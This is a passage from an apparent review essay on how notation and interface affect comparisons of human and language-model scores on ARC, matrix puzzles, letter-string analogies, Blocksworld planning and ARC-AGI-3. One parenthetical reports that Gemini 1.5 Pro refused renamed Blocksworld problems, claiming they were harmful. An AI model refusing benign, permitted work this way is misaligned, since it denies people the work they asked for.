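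It also doesn't show that ARC requires only perception. The model learned from hundreds of ARC tasks and was retrained on each new one, which is a way of inferring a rule even if nobody can read the rule afterwards. On ARC-AGI-2, whose tasks need more reasoning steps, the combined model scored only 11.1%. Wang and colleagues report 54.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro on that benchmark and attribute it mainly to longer thinking. If perception were the only obstacle, longer thinking would help only by helping a model read the grid.

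### Can perception be separated from reasoning?

The two-stage experiments treat perception as a step that produces a finished description, which reasoning then works on. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) rejected this view in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*. They defined high-level perception as making sense of complex data in terms of concepts, and they criticised AI programs that started from representations a programmer had written by hand. A well-known example was BACON, which rediscovered scientific laws from tables of measurements. Choosing which measurements to put in the table is already much of the scientist's work.

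Chalmers and colleagues rejected one possible defense of such programs, that a separate module will eventually supply the representations. They argued that no such module is possible "even in principle", because a good representation depends on the context and on what the thinker is trying to do.

The rotation puzzle illustrates their point. Someone could describe the bottom right corner as an L of three blue cells next to a yellow one, or as a square with one yellow corner. Both are accurate, but the second makes it much easier to guess that the yellow cell works like the hand of a dial. A solver can find out which description is useful only by comparing the examples, which is itself reasoning. A model that describes each grid separately can't make that comparison. In the sample description that Wang and colleagues print, the corner is an L-shaped or angular object. The description also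 puts two of the green cells one row too high, which breaks the green shape apart.

Separate descriptions can therefore make a capable reasoner look weak by leaving out the feature that matters, or make a weak reasoner look capable if the prompt happens to ask for that feature.

Bongard problems have the same property. One depends on whether a shape has a horizontal or a vertical "neck", which hardly anyone would mention when describing a single drawing. In another, the drawings show a triangle on the concave side of an arc. Langenfeld and colleagues found that models did about as well as people on earlier problems about triangles or concavity, but their system never proposed the rule that combined them. It is hard to say whether the system missed the arrangement or didn't consider it as a possible rule.

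Other researchers on analogy disagree and treat building a representation and comparing it with another as separate steps. The claim that perception and reasoning can't be separated "even in principle" seems too strong for ARC. The colour of a cell doesn't depend on the rule. If a model puts the yellow cell in the wrong corner, it has misread the grid, and an experimenter can detect this by asking it to copy the grid. Deciding which cells belong together and which of their properties matter is harder to separate from reasoning.

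Much of o3's trouble with the ConceptARC images came from misreading cells, and presenting the grids as digits largely removed that problem. But even a perfect copy of the grid doesn't group the cells into objects. A description can list cells, objects, or the relations between objects, and each of these leaves the solver less to work out than the one before. A model therefore has no single score "with perception removed", because its score depends on how much of the puzzle the description already solves.

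## What happens when people and models receive the same format?

If people solved ARC puzzles from digits, as models usually do, their score would supply the missing H(text). No published experiment seems to report such a score. Beger and colleagues write that nobody had tested this. Wang and colleagues print one task both as a picture and as lists of digits, and state that the lists are far harder for people, but they don't report an experiment. *H-ARC* (2024), the study behind the 64% human average on ARC's public evaluation set, used coloured grids. Its participants had three attempts at each task and an editor that let them recolour several cells at once or copy and paste.

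Wang and colleagues are probably right that people would do worse with digits. But to compare people with models, we need to know how much worse, which an illustration can't show.

For other kinds of puzzles, researchers have given people and models the same text. This measures H(text) − M(text) directly, so the gap they find can't be due to a difference in materials.

### Matrix puzzles rewritten as digits

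Raven's Progressive Matrices is a picture test that psychologists use to measure how well people reason about unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle is a 3×3 arrangement of figures with the last one missing. Here is a simple puzzle of this kind, described in words:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| White circle | White square | White triangle |
| Grey square | Grey triangle | Grey circle |
| Black triangle | Black circle | ? |

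Each row has one shading and contains all three shapes, so the missing figure is a black square. To turn the puzzle into digits, let the left digit in each cell stand for the shape (4 for a circle, 7 for a square, 1 for a triangle) and the right digit for the shading (2 for white, 8 for grey, 5 for black):

```
[4 2] [7 2] [1 2]
[7 8] [1 8] [4 8]
[1 5] [4 5] [ ? ]
```

The answer is now 7 5.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built a test out of such digit matrices. They generated new puzzles from the kinds of rule that Raven's test uses, so neither people nor models could have seen them before. Forty students and GPT-3, then one of the strongest language models, took the test. GPT-3 did better than the average student on every type of problem, although the best student got everything right. The size of GPT-3's lead depended heavily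 on the answer format. Its odds of a right answer (right answers per wrong one) were 1.9 times the students' when both had to write the answer, and 6.3 times when both chose from a list.

Later work supports the basic result. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) replicated the digit-matrix effects with Mixtral-8x7B, an open model. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) report scores of 71.5% for people recruited online, 81.3% for GPT-3.5 and 81.0% for GPT-4.

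### Do the digits remove the visual difficulty?

Converting a picture puzzle into digits removes some work that might count as reasoning. Someone looking at the picture has to pick out the figures and notice that shape and shading vary separately. In the digit version, the puzzle's writer has already done this. Webb and colleagues acknowledge the difference and describe the digits as "already parsed and disentangled".

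Using digits instead of pictures seems to have made little difference to people. The students' error rates were close to those of 80 people who had taken the picture-based Raven's test in an earlier study, and the same types of problem were difficult in both. This comparison is the closest thing to a measurement of H(image) − H(text) for this kind of puzzle, and the difference is near zero. But the two groups were different people solving different problems, so if the students were stronger, that could have hidden any difficulty the digits added. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, also report that Melanie Mitchell doubted whether digit matrices were as complex and difficult as Raven's puzzles.

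Even if people solve matrix puzzles as well with digits as with figures, they could still do much worse on ARC when its grids are shown as digits. Each cell of a matrix puzzle contains only a few digits, and each digit stands for a property of a whole figure. In ARC, each digit gives only the colour of one cell, so the reader still has to find the objects in a grid of up to 900 cells.

Lewis and Mitchell also changed the digit matrices in two ways. In one version, the blank could be anywhere in the matrix rather than always at the bottom right. In the other, symbols replaced the digits. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

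| Version | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, blank at the bottom right | 71.5 | 81.3 | 81.0 |
| Digits, blank anywhere | 77.1 | 48.0 | 47.7 |
| Symbols, blank at the bottom right | 70.4 | 79.0 | 79.2 |

GPT-4 was 9.5 points ahead of people on the original puzzles and 29.4 points behind when the blank could be anywhere. People and models had the same text both times. GPT-4 could identify the blank in all nine positions Lewis and Mitchell checked, so it hadn't simply failed to find it. It probably did better on the original puzzles because a blank at the end lets a model solve the puzzle by continuing the text, which language models are trained to do.

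Replacing digits with symbols made almost no difference to how well people or models did. However, Lewis and Mitchell had to leave out puzzles in which the digits go up or down, because symbols have no order. Webb and colleagues had found those puzzles harder for both students and GPT-3. Leaving them out may have made the symbol version slightly easier overall, which would hide a small drop in performance caused by the symbols.

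These models date from 2022 and 2023, so their scores are not evidence of what current models can do. The results still show that two comparisons can differ on whether people or models do better, even when each gives both groups the same format.

### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

A longer dispute concerns letter-string analogies, puzzles that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m. Webb and colleagues included such puzzles in their 2022 study, and GPT-3 did better overall than a group of 57 students.

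Hodel and West suspected that GPT-3 relied on having seen the ordinary alphabet so often. They gave it and 121 students a shuffled alphabet to use instead. The examples below need only two stretches of it:

```
7th to 12th letters:    f z t n j r
17th to 22nd letters:   g m u o p d
```

They also made some of the puzzles skip a letter. The last two rows below use their alphabet:

| Version | Example | Question | Answer |
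|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alphabet, next letter | a b c d → a b c e | i j k l | i j k m |
| Shuffled alphabet, next letter | f z t n → f z t j | g m u o | g m u p |
| Shuffled alphabet, skipping a letter | f z t n → f z t r | g m u o | g m u d |

With the shuffled alphabet and a skipped letter, GPT-3 solved fewer than 10% of the puzzles in four of the six types. The students still scored high, close to their scores with the ordinary alphabet. GPT-3 did much better at deleting a repeated letter and at sorting, where the answer uses only letters already in the string.

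Lewis and Mitchell ran a larger test with 28 partly shuffled alphabets and some made of symbols. On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all the alphabets, people scored 75.4%, GPT-3 48.8% and GPT-4 45.2%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse with unfamiliar ones, especially those made of symbols. GPT-4 could follow the order of the new alphabets, answering correctly every time when asked which letter came next and nearly every time when asked which came before.

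The gap was much smaller on harder puzzles. When the question differed from the example in one more way, such as running backwards, people's scores fell to 35.8% and GPT-4's to 27.1%.

### Was GPT-4 failing at analogy or at counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy. They argued that a solver has to convert letters into positions to work out how far apart they are, and that language models were bad at counting. They found that GPT-4 did significantly worse than people on the shuffled alphabet, but about as well when it could write and run code, which it used to look up the letters' positions.

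Lewis and Mitchell disagree that the puzzles require counting, since a solver can see that p comes after o in the shuffled alphabet without knowing that o is the 20th letter. They also point out that code helped less with sorting and with correcting a wrong letter, where positions are less useful.

The code also changes the puzzle's format. Once the letters become positions, f z t n → f z t j becomes 7 8 9 10 → 7 8 9 11, and the question becomes 17 18 19 20. GPT-4 with code was therefore solving an equivalent puzzle in a familiar form, while people worked with the letters.

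Another problem with the experiment is that the prompt without code told GPT-4 to give only the answer, whereas with code GPT-4 was free to write out its reasoning and usually did so at length. The improvement could have come from the reasoning, the code or both, so the experiment is weak evidence that counting was the obstacle.

Newer models have made the original failure a matter of history. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave the shuffled-alphabet puzzles to five recent models, apparently without code. The human score in the table is from the 2024 study:

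| Solver | Letters one apart (%) | Letters two apart (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |
| People | – | 51.5 |

On the harder puzzles, GPT-5.4 scores almost 46 points higher than people and GLM-5.3 scores 22 points lower, so the format is no longer too difficult for language models in general. Some large weaknesses don't show up in the averages. For example, Qwen3.8-27B solved only 3% of the harder puzzles that involved correcting a wrong letter.

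The human score of 51.5% is also an uncertain baseline. It comes from 97 people recruited online, who were each paid three dollars to attempt six puzzles. Hodel and West reported much stronger performance from their students on puzzles of the same design. Their practice example used the shuffled alphabet, whereas the one in the 2024 study used the ordinary alphabet. Matching the puzzles therefore did not produce a single human baseline, though the difference may come from either the instructions or the people.

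What counts as matched instructions is also unclear. Lewis and Mitchell tried giving the GPT models a prompt similar to the instructions people received, including a solved example. The models did better with a shorter prompt that had no solved example, so the researchers used that one.

### Stories and logic problems in the same words

In another of Lewis and Mitchell's experiments, people and models read exactly the same prose. They read a short story and decided which of two other stories had the same pattern of cause and effect. People were right 78% of the time whether the correct story came first or second. GPT-4 got all 18 problems right when the correct story came first, but only 13 when it came second. So GPT-4 was 22 percentage points ahead of people in the first order and about 6 points behind in the second.

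Rewriting the correct story to sound less like the original lowered GPT-4's score from 86% to 72% and people's from 78% to 70%. There were only 18 stories, so GPT-4's larger drop could be due to chance.

The subject matter of a problem can also change its difficulty while the logic stays the same, which psychologists call a content effect. For example, someone might argue that all cats are animals and all tabbies are animals, so all tabbies are cats. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises. The mistake is obvious if "tabbies" is replaced with "dogs".

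In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) gave people and models the same logic problems, including syllogisms and the Wason card task. Both generally did better when their knowledge of the world supported the correct answer. On the card task, however, large models did much better than people and made different mistakes.

The shared pattern is stronger evidence of similarity than equal averages would be, because it shows that some of the same changes help or hurt both people and models. It doesn't show that they reason the same way, since a model could have learned the pattern from human-written text. The models in that study are now old, but a study of how people and models choose goals found that at least one more recent model is also sensitive to subject matter.

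### A model using the human interface

Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) used a potion-brewing game in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*. On each turn, the player chooses any one of six potions and guesses its recipe, which is two or four ingredients in the right order. The flask fills only if the guess is right. After 144 turns, players take a surprise test in which they have to brew each potion.

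In the main comparison, the 175 human participants played a game with pictures, while the models got a text version with a written record of every earlier turn. A second text version had the same structure but used acrobatic moves in place of potions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right sequence on 7% of learning turns with potions and 45% with acrobatics. The other models' scores changed much less. No people played the acrobatic version, so the results don't show whether changing the story would have affected them as much.

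To check whether the difference in format explained their results, the researchers rebuilt the original website and had GPT-5.4 play on it, as a person would. The table gives average percentages:

| | People, on the website | GPT-5, in text | GPT-5.4, on the website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recipe while learning | 40 | 87 | 27 |
| Right recipe in the final test | 64 | 22 | 18 |
| Chose a two-ingredient potion | 61 | 93 | 93 |
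| Chose the same potion as on the turn before | 54 | 93 | 84 |

People tried different potions and gradually learned their recipes. GPT-5 usually found one easy recipe and kept repeating it, which gave it a high score during learning and a low one in the test. GPT-5.4 also kept choosing the same potion and ingredients, but did so whether or not they worked, and its median score during learning was zero.

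These results make it unlikely that the text format alone caused the difference between people and models. Molinaro and colleagues warn, however, that matching the interface introduces a new confound, because a model that behaves differently on the website may have trouble seeing it. If GPT-5.4 didn't detect that the flask had stayed empty, it had no reason to try a different recipe, and its perceptual error would look like a preference for repetition.

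The drop from 87% to 27% doesn't measure the format effect either. GPT-5 ran at its minimal reasoning setting, while GPT-5.4, a newer model, ran at medium. One might expect both changes to help, so the website could well have lowered performance, but estimating by how much would require testing the same model at the same setting in both formats.

The text version has its own mismatch, because people had to remember their earlier guesses while the models had a record of them. When the researchers showed the models only the most recent turns, most models became less accurate, but their choice of potions barely changed. Better memory therefore doesn't seem to explain why the models chose differently from people, though trimming the record is only a rough imitation of human memory.

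### Why the same format can still be unequally hard

Giving everyone the same text gives them the same information, but the text can still be easier for one solver to use than for another. In some of Webb and colleagues' digit matrices, for example, one cell in each row or column contains all the digits from the other two. The digits can be lined up from cell to cell or put in a different order without affecting the rule. Reordering them roughly halved the students' odds of a right answer but cut GPT-3's by about 94%. GPT-3 still had the higher average on these puzzles, so the overall scores didn't show how much more it depended on the layout than the students did.

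Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) use digit matrices in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* to explain why similar overall scores are weak evidence of similar reasoning. They recommend checking whether the same changes make problems harder for people and models, then comparing several models to see what produces the similarity. GPT-3 only partly passes the first check, because reordering the digits worsened both its performance and the students', but by very different amounts.

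An experiment that gave people ARC grids as digits would supply the missing human score, but it would have the same limits. We still wouldn't know how many failures came from not finding the rule and how many from losing track of the columns.

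## Does a high score in a familiar format show that a model can handle novelty?

Every ARC task has its own rule, which should be new to the solver, but the notation is much less novel. ARC tasks have been public since 2019, almost always as lists of the digits 0 to 9, and a model may have trained on many of them. It could then start a new task already knowing, for example, that 0 is usually the background. A person trying ARC for the first time has had no such practice, though they have spent a lifetime looking at coloured shapes.

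If practice with the notation raises a model's score, the score doesn't reflect general reasoning alone. One way to check is to change the notation, keep the puzzles the same, and measure how far the score falls.

### ARC with punctuation marks instead of digits

Beger and colleagues tried this after noticing how often models' rules relied on the numbers that stood for colours. They replaced every digit in the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 with a symbol (! for 0, ? for 1, & for 2 and so on). GPT-5.2 attempted both versions twice, at medium effort and with the same prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

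| Tasks | Digits, first run | Digits, second run | Symbols, first run | Symbols, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2 | 80.8 | 63.2 | 67.1 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5 | 23.5 | 16.8 | 13.5 |

The symbols lowered GPT-5.2's score on ARC-AGI-1 by about 14 points, or a sixth. Two runs of the same version differed by only about four points, so luck is unlikely to explain the drop. On ARC-AGI-2, its score fell by about eight points, or a third, but this result is less certain because the set has only 120 tasks.

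Beger and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 has overfitted to the digits, meaning that training has tied some of its skill to this encoding, though they call the experiment preliminary. GPT-5.2 also kept most of its ARC-AGI-1 score, solving about 65% of the tasks in a notation that it had probably never seen used for ARC.

### What could explain the drop?

One possible explanation is practice with ARC's digits. Another is that digits offer numerical shortcuts that symbols don't. Or the symbols may be harder to read, because punctuation marks can merge with neighbouring characters into one token, and characters such as # and / have other meanings in computer code.

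Other substitutions could help to separate these explanations. Here is a very small puzzle in four notations, the last of which uses the symbols from the experiment:

```
                  Example 1      Example 2      Test
Usual digits      3 8  →  8      1 5  →  5      9 4  →
Digits swapped    7 2  →  2      6 9  →  9      3 1  →
Letters           k d  →  d      c m  →  m      r f  →
Symbols           @ ~  →  ~      ? %  →  %      / #  →
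```

The intended rule is to copy the colour on the right. With the usual digits, "copy the larger number" also fits both examples, but it gives 9 on the test instead of 4. Swapping the digits among themselves makes that rule fail on the first example. (In other tasks a numerical shortcut happens to give the right answer, so removing shortcuts could lower a score or raise it.)

The explanations predict different results:

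| Explanation | Digits swapped | Letters | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has practised ARC's usual colour code | Score falls | Score falls | Score falls |
| The model has practised grids of digits in general | No change | Score falls | Score falls |
| The model uses numerical shortcuts | Similar average, but different tasks solved with each swap | Score changes | Score changes |
| The symbols are hard to read | No change | No change | Score falls |

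Beger and colleagues tested only the symbols, and a drop in scores with symbols is compatible with every explanation in the table. Lewis and Mitchell's results on matrix puzzles are weak evidence against the last explanation, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did about as well with symbols as with digits. But those models were older and the puzzles were much smaller.

Even the full set of tests could give misleading results. Developers can train a model on recoloured copies of ARC tasks, as Hu and colleagues did with their vision model. Such a model would handle swapped digits well even though it had practised the format heavily. Letters have an alphabetical order, so a model might find shortcuts there too. GPT-5.2 may also have seen these tasks with their answers, since both evaluation sets are public. An answer learned in digits might be harder to recall in symbols. Comparing digits and symbols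 on newly written tasks would rule out remembered answers as the cause of any difference.

### The model that knew ARC's colours

More direct evidence of training on ARC comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. *ARC Prize 2025* quotes a line from its reasoning on one task: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." The model had received only lists of integers, and the harness (the software that passes tasks to the model and collects its answers) mentions neither ARC nor colours. Yet 3 is green and 6 is magenta in the standard ARC viewer. A model that knew the ten colours but not their numbers would have a 1 in 90 chance of guessing both correctly.

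Gemini had therefore almost certainly learned ARC's colour code in training, and it recognised the format from the lists alone. ARC Prize (2025) argues that this allows a new kind of overfitting. Keeping the test tasks private stops a model from memorising their answers. But if the private tasks are very similar to the public ones, a model trained on enough public tasks may do well on the private ones yet struggle with less similar tasks. ARC Prize believes this is happening with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, though it can't tell whether developers intended it.

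The quoted line doesn't show that knowing the colours helped Gemini. A model that calls 3 "green" may solve no more puzzles than one that calls it 3, and ARC Prize says it can't measure the size of any benefit. The line also doesn't show that Gemini had seen that particular task before. Knowing the format isn't cheating, because ARC Prize publishes training tasks partly to demonstrate the format.

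The 14-point drop comes from a different company's model and may have other causes, so it isn't a reliable estimate of the benefit.

### Asking different questions about the same puzzles

The form of the answer is familiar too, since an ARC task always asks for a completed grid. *PotARCin* (2026) adds five other tests of the same tasks, which it calls definition, classification, generation, editing and inversion. These are the percentages passed on the ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, with the first three models at low reasoning effort:

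| Model | Usual output grid | Weakest of the five tests | Strongest of the five tests | All five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 73.6 | 85.1 | 46.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 75.9 | 88.2 | 58.2 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 87.6 | 66.8 | 91.0 | 37.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 63.5 | 85.8 | 38.6 |

Passing all five tests is much harder than passing one, which helps explain the sharp drop in the last column. If GPT-5.4's results on the five tests were unrelated, it would pass all of them on 34% of tasks, but it did so on 46.6%. Kimi K2.5 did at least as well on each new test as on the usual one. These results give little evidence that the models can only fill in a puzzle's grid.

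As on ConceptARC, though, a correct grid is weak evidence that a model fully understands the rule. On at least 37.6% of the tasks, GPT-5.4 must have produced the right grid but failed at least one other test. These tasks have also been public for years, so the models may be unusually familiar with them.

### Planning problems with the names changed

Researchers have used renaming for longer in planning. In Blocksworld, a standard test problem, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with unrelated words in place of the names of actions and facts. "Pick up" becomes "attack", and "a is on b" becomes "a craves b". One of the ordinary rules is roughly this:

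*To pick up a block, your hand must be empty, and the block must be on the table with nothing on top of it.*

The renamed rule might read:

*To attack an object, there must be harmony, and the object must have planet and province.*

The two versions have the same structure, but knowing about real blocks helps a solver with the second version only if the solver recognizes the blocks problem despite the different names.

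Early language models did extremely badly at it. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, used 600 problems with three to five blocks. The best of the ordinary language models solved 62.6% of the plain problems, and none reached 5% on the renamed ones. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) took such results as a sign of "approximate retrieval", meaning that the models were recalling something similar instead of working out a plan. (Gemini 1.5 Pro has no score for the renamed problems because it refused to answer them, claiming that they were harmful.)

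OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones. Its score fell to 37.3% when random strings replaced the words, although that version also used a different style of prompt. Its average time per problem rose from 40 seconds on the plain problems to 83 on the renamed ones and 111 on the random-string ones. It also wrongly called 11.5% of the solvable random-string problems impossible, a mistake it never made with the plain ones.

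The effect has since become much smaller for the strongest models. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. They then replaced every name, including the names of objects, with a random string. Each model had one attempt at each problem, without tools:

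| Solver | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched a prize-winning planning program on problems with meaningless names, which is hard to explain as recall triggered by familiar words. It could still have recognised the problems by their structure, and its written reasoning shows that it often did in four of the eight domains. But recognition doesn't seem to have kept its score up. With the meaningless names, it lost seven of the 104 problems it had solved in those four domains and seven of the 141 it had solved in the other four.

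The random strings did make Gemini 3.1 Pro use many more reasoning tokens, and it sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. A lower limit would probably have caused a larger drop in its score.

Weaker models remain sensitive to names. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) changed progressively more of the names in 40 Blocksworld problems. Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, solved 67.5% with the original names, 47.5% with half changed and 40.0% with all changed. Renaming did not alter the shortest solutions, so the problems themselves had not become harder. The model failed more often because it chose actions that broke the rules or wrote actions incorrectly.

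### Some new names are harder than others

Testing a model on a single renamed version of a puzzle can be misleading. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) gave QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, 300 Blocksworld puzzles under 15 different sets of names. The model solved 96% of the puzzles with the ordinary names and between 5% and 47% with the new ones.

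The model did worst when the new names belonged together, such as "plant" and "harvest" or terms from a court case, and better when they were unrelated. Related names probably suggest a false account of how the actions work, which the model then has to ignore. So the low scores may reflect interference from the new names as well as the loss of the old ones.

One of the 15 sets used random strings. With that set, QwQ-32B recognised the puzzle as Blocksworld and reasoned for only about 2,000 tokens, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for the other sets. It had probably seen a similar version in training. An evaluator would have to check that the model hadn't seen the strings before, even though random strings look like the most neutral choice.

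The researchers also examined how the model represented the new names. A language model represents each word internally as a list of numbers, which changes with the context. At first, the representation of "attack" had little in common with those of the words for picking up a block in the other versions, but they grew more alike over roughly the first 7,000 tokens of reasoning. When the researchers inserted representations from late in successful attempts into the early part of new ones, accuracy rose from 33% to as much as 43%. This suggests that QwQ-32B was working out what the names meant from the rules, and that doing so helped it solve the puzzles.

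### Changing the rules as well as the notation

Unlike renaming, a counterfactual variant changes one of the problem's usual assumptions, so the same question can have a different answer. For example, 46 + 35 is 81 in base ten. In base nine, 6 + 5 makes one nine and two left over, so the solver writes 2 and carries 1, and the answer is 82. The method is the same, but anyone who relies on remembered base-ten sums will get the base-nine answer wrong.

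In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built variants of 11 tasks, including chess with the knights' and bishops' starting positions swapped and a version of Python that counts from one instead of zero. GPT-4 and three other models generally did better than chance on the variants but consistently worse than on the usual versions. The researchers concluded that the models had some general skill but often relied on procedures that worked only under the usual assumptions.

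A model could also fail because it hadn't understood the change. Wu and colleagues therefore added a simpler question to each variant. For base nine, they asked which number comes after a given one. A model that answers 20 for the number after 18 has understood the notation, so if it gets a sum wrong, the error is more likely to be in the addition.

Those models are now more than three years old. GPT-5.4 scores above 97% on the shuffled-alphabet puzzles, which change a familiar assumption in a similar way. Poor results on counterfactual tasks in 2023 therefore don't show what the strongest current models can do.

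An evaluator can also avoid familiar notation from the start. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tests models on writing logical proofs in a language small enough to define in a short prompt. The symbols have no meaning outside the problem, so stored knowledge should help little. On one of the simpler tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 35% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%.

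Unfamiliar notation can also hide a model's ability. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often had a good plan for a proof but made mistakes in carrying it out. Their checking program ignores small slips in notation and reports the first real error in the reasoning, which makes it easier to tell the two apart.

### People also struggle with unfamiliar notation

A lower score in a new notation doesn't by itself show that a solver had memorised answers. Most people would add more slowly in base nine and make more mistakes, but that wouldn't mean they had never understood addition. Skill usually depends partly on practice with a particular notation, for people as well as models.

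People don't always do worse, however. Lewis and Mitchell's shuffled alphabets lowered the scores of GPT-3 and GPT-4 but hardly affected people's. The useful measure is how much more a model loses than people do when both face the same change:

**[M(familiar) − M(unfamiliar)] − [H(familiar) − H(unfamiliar)]**

GPT-5.2 lost 14 points when symbols replaced digits in ARC, but Beger and colleagues didn't test people on either version. If people lost 10 points from the same change, GPT-5.2's loss would look fairly ordinary, but if they lost nothing, it would suggest that GPT-5.2 depends unusually heavily on the digits.

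The equivalent change for people who work from pictures isn't obvious. Recolouring the cells would probably make little difference to them, so GPT-5.2 would look fragile by comparison. But people reading grids as text might find punctuation marks much harder than digits, since they could no longer rely on their habit of seeing 0 as empty.

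## When people play a game on screen and models receive data, what do the scores compare?

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, consists of 135 short games. Nobody tells players the rules or the goal, so they have to work out what each key does and what counts as winning, and then win. People play on a screen, while models receive the screen as lists of numbers.

ARC Prize published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It keeps 55 others private for testing commercial models and another 55 for its annual competition. The private games are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones.

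### What people see and what models receive

A person sees a board of up to 64×64 cells in 16 colours and plays with a few keys and the mouse. The screen highlights the available actions. The board changes only in response to an action, so quick reactions don't help.

A model receives the same board as JSON. According to ARC Prize's *Game Schema*, each turn brings one or more frames, which are grids of integers from 0 to 15. An animation that a person would watch reaches the model as several grids in a row. Here is an object from a sample game in the documentation, followed by a reply in which a model clicks on a cell:

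```
10 10 10 10 10
10 10 10 10 10
 8  8  8  8  8
 8  8  8  8  8
 8  8  8  8  8

{"actions": [{"action_type": "ACTION6", "x": 32, "y": 32}]}
```

A person sees a small square in two colours and points at it.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* states that people and AI "received identical information". Both got the same short prompt and a list of available actions. The colours people see and the integers models receive carry the same information, but may not be equally easy to reason with. The controls also differ. A person who presses the up arrow can guess what it will do, but a model has to write ACTION1, and the published system prompt doesn't mention directions. Each frame a model receives consists entirely of numbers, even though ARC Prize kept numbers and letters out of the games so that players wouldn't need cultural knowledge.

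### How moves become a score

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* bases the score on how many actions a model needs compared with people. For each level a model finishes, ARC Prize divides the human baseline number of actions by the model's number and squares the result, up to a maximum of 1.15. An unfinished level scores zero. The score for a game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1.

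In an invented game with three levels, four people finish level 2 in 14, 18, 20 and 31 actions. The baseline is the "upper median", which for four people is the third-best result, 20 actions.

| Level | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | (10/8)² = 1.56, reduced to 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | (20/40)² = 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30 | Not finished | 0 | 0 |

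**(1.15 + 0.50 + 0) / (1 + 2 + 3) = 27.5%**

A further rule limits the game score to the weight of the finished levels, here 3/6 or 50%, but this model is already below that. If it had finished level 3 in 60 actions, it would have scored 40%. So a model can finish every level and still get a low score. (The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3*, the technical report, limits the ratio to 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow a level score of 1.32. The text of the report agrees with the documentation.)

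Only actions affect the score, so a model can think for as long as it likes before each move. The people in ARC Prize's tests had 90 minutes and received a fixed fee plus $5 for each game they solved, so they had a reason to hurry but no financial reason to save moves. Some still restarted levels to solve them more efficiently. In Fansher and colleagues' Tower of Hanoi experiments, people who worked on screen used more moves than people who worked in their heads. The human baseline might well have been lower if ARC Prize had asked people to use as few actions as possible.

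### What "human level" means on this benchmark

ARC Prize tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco, usually with ten or more people per game and one attempt each. It kept a game only if at least two people solved all of it, which is what it means when it states that humans can solve 100% of the games. On the public games, people solved every level in 145 of the 342 attempts (42%).

The baseline for a level includes only the people who finished it, who may be very few. Twelve people tried the public game sp80, and two finished its last level. That level has the largest weight in the game, and its baseline comes from the slower of those two people.

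A score of 100% thus corresponds roughly to a typical successful player, who is better than a typical player. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The average would probably be lower on the private games, which are harder.

### How memory changed the scores

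When ARC Prize released the benchmark, the best model it tested scored 0.5%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% on the private games for commercial models.

OpenAI thought this was surprisingly low and looked for the cause in the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes on them. But if it had worked out that one key rotates a block and that a door opens when the block matches a pattern, and hadn't put this in its notes, it would have to work it out again on the next turn.

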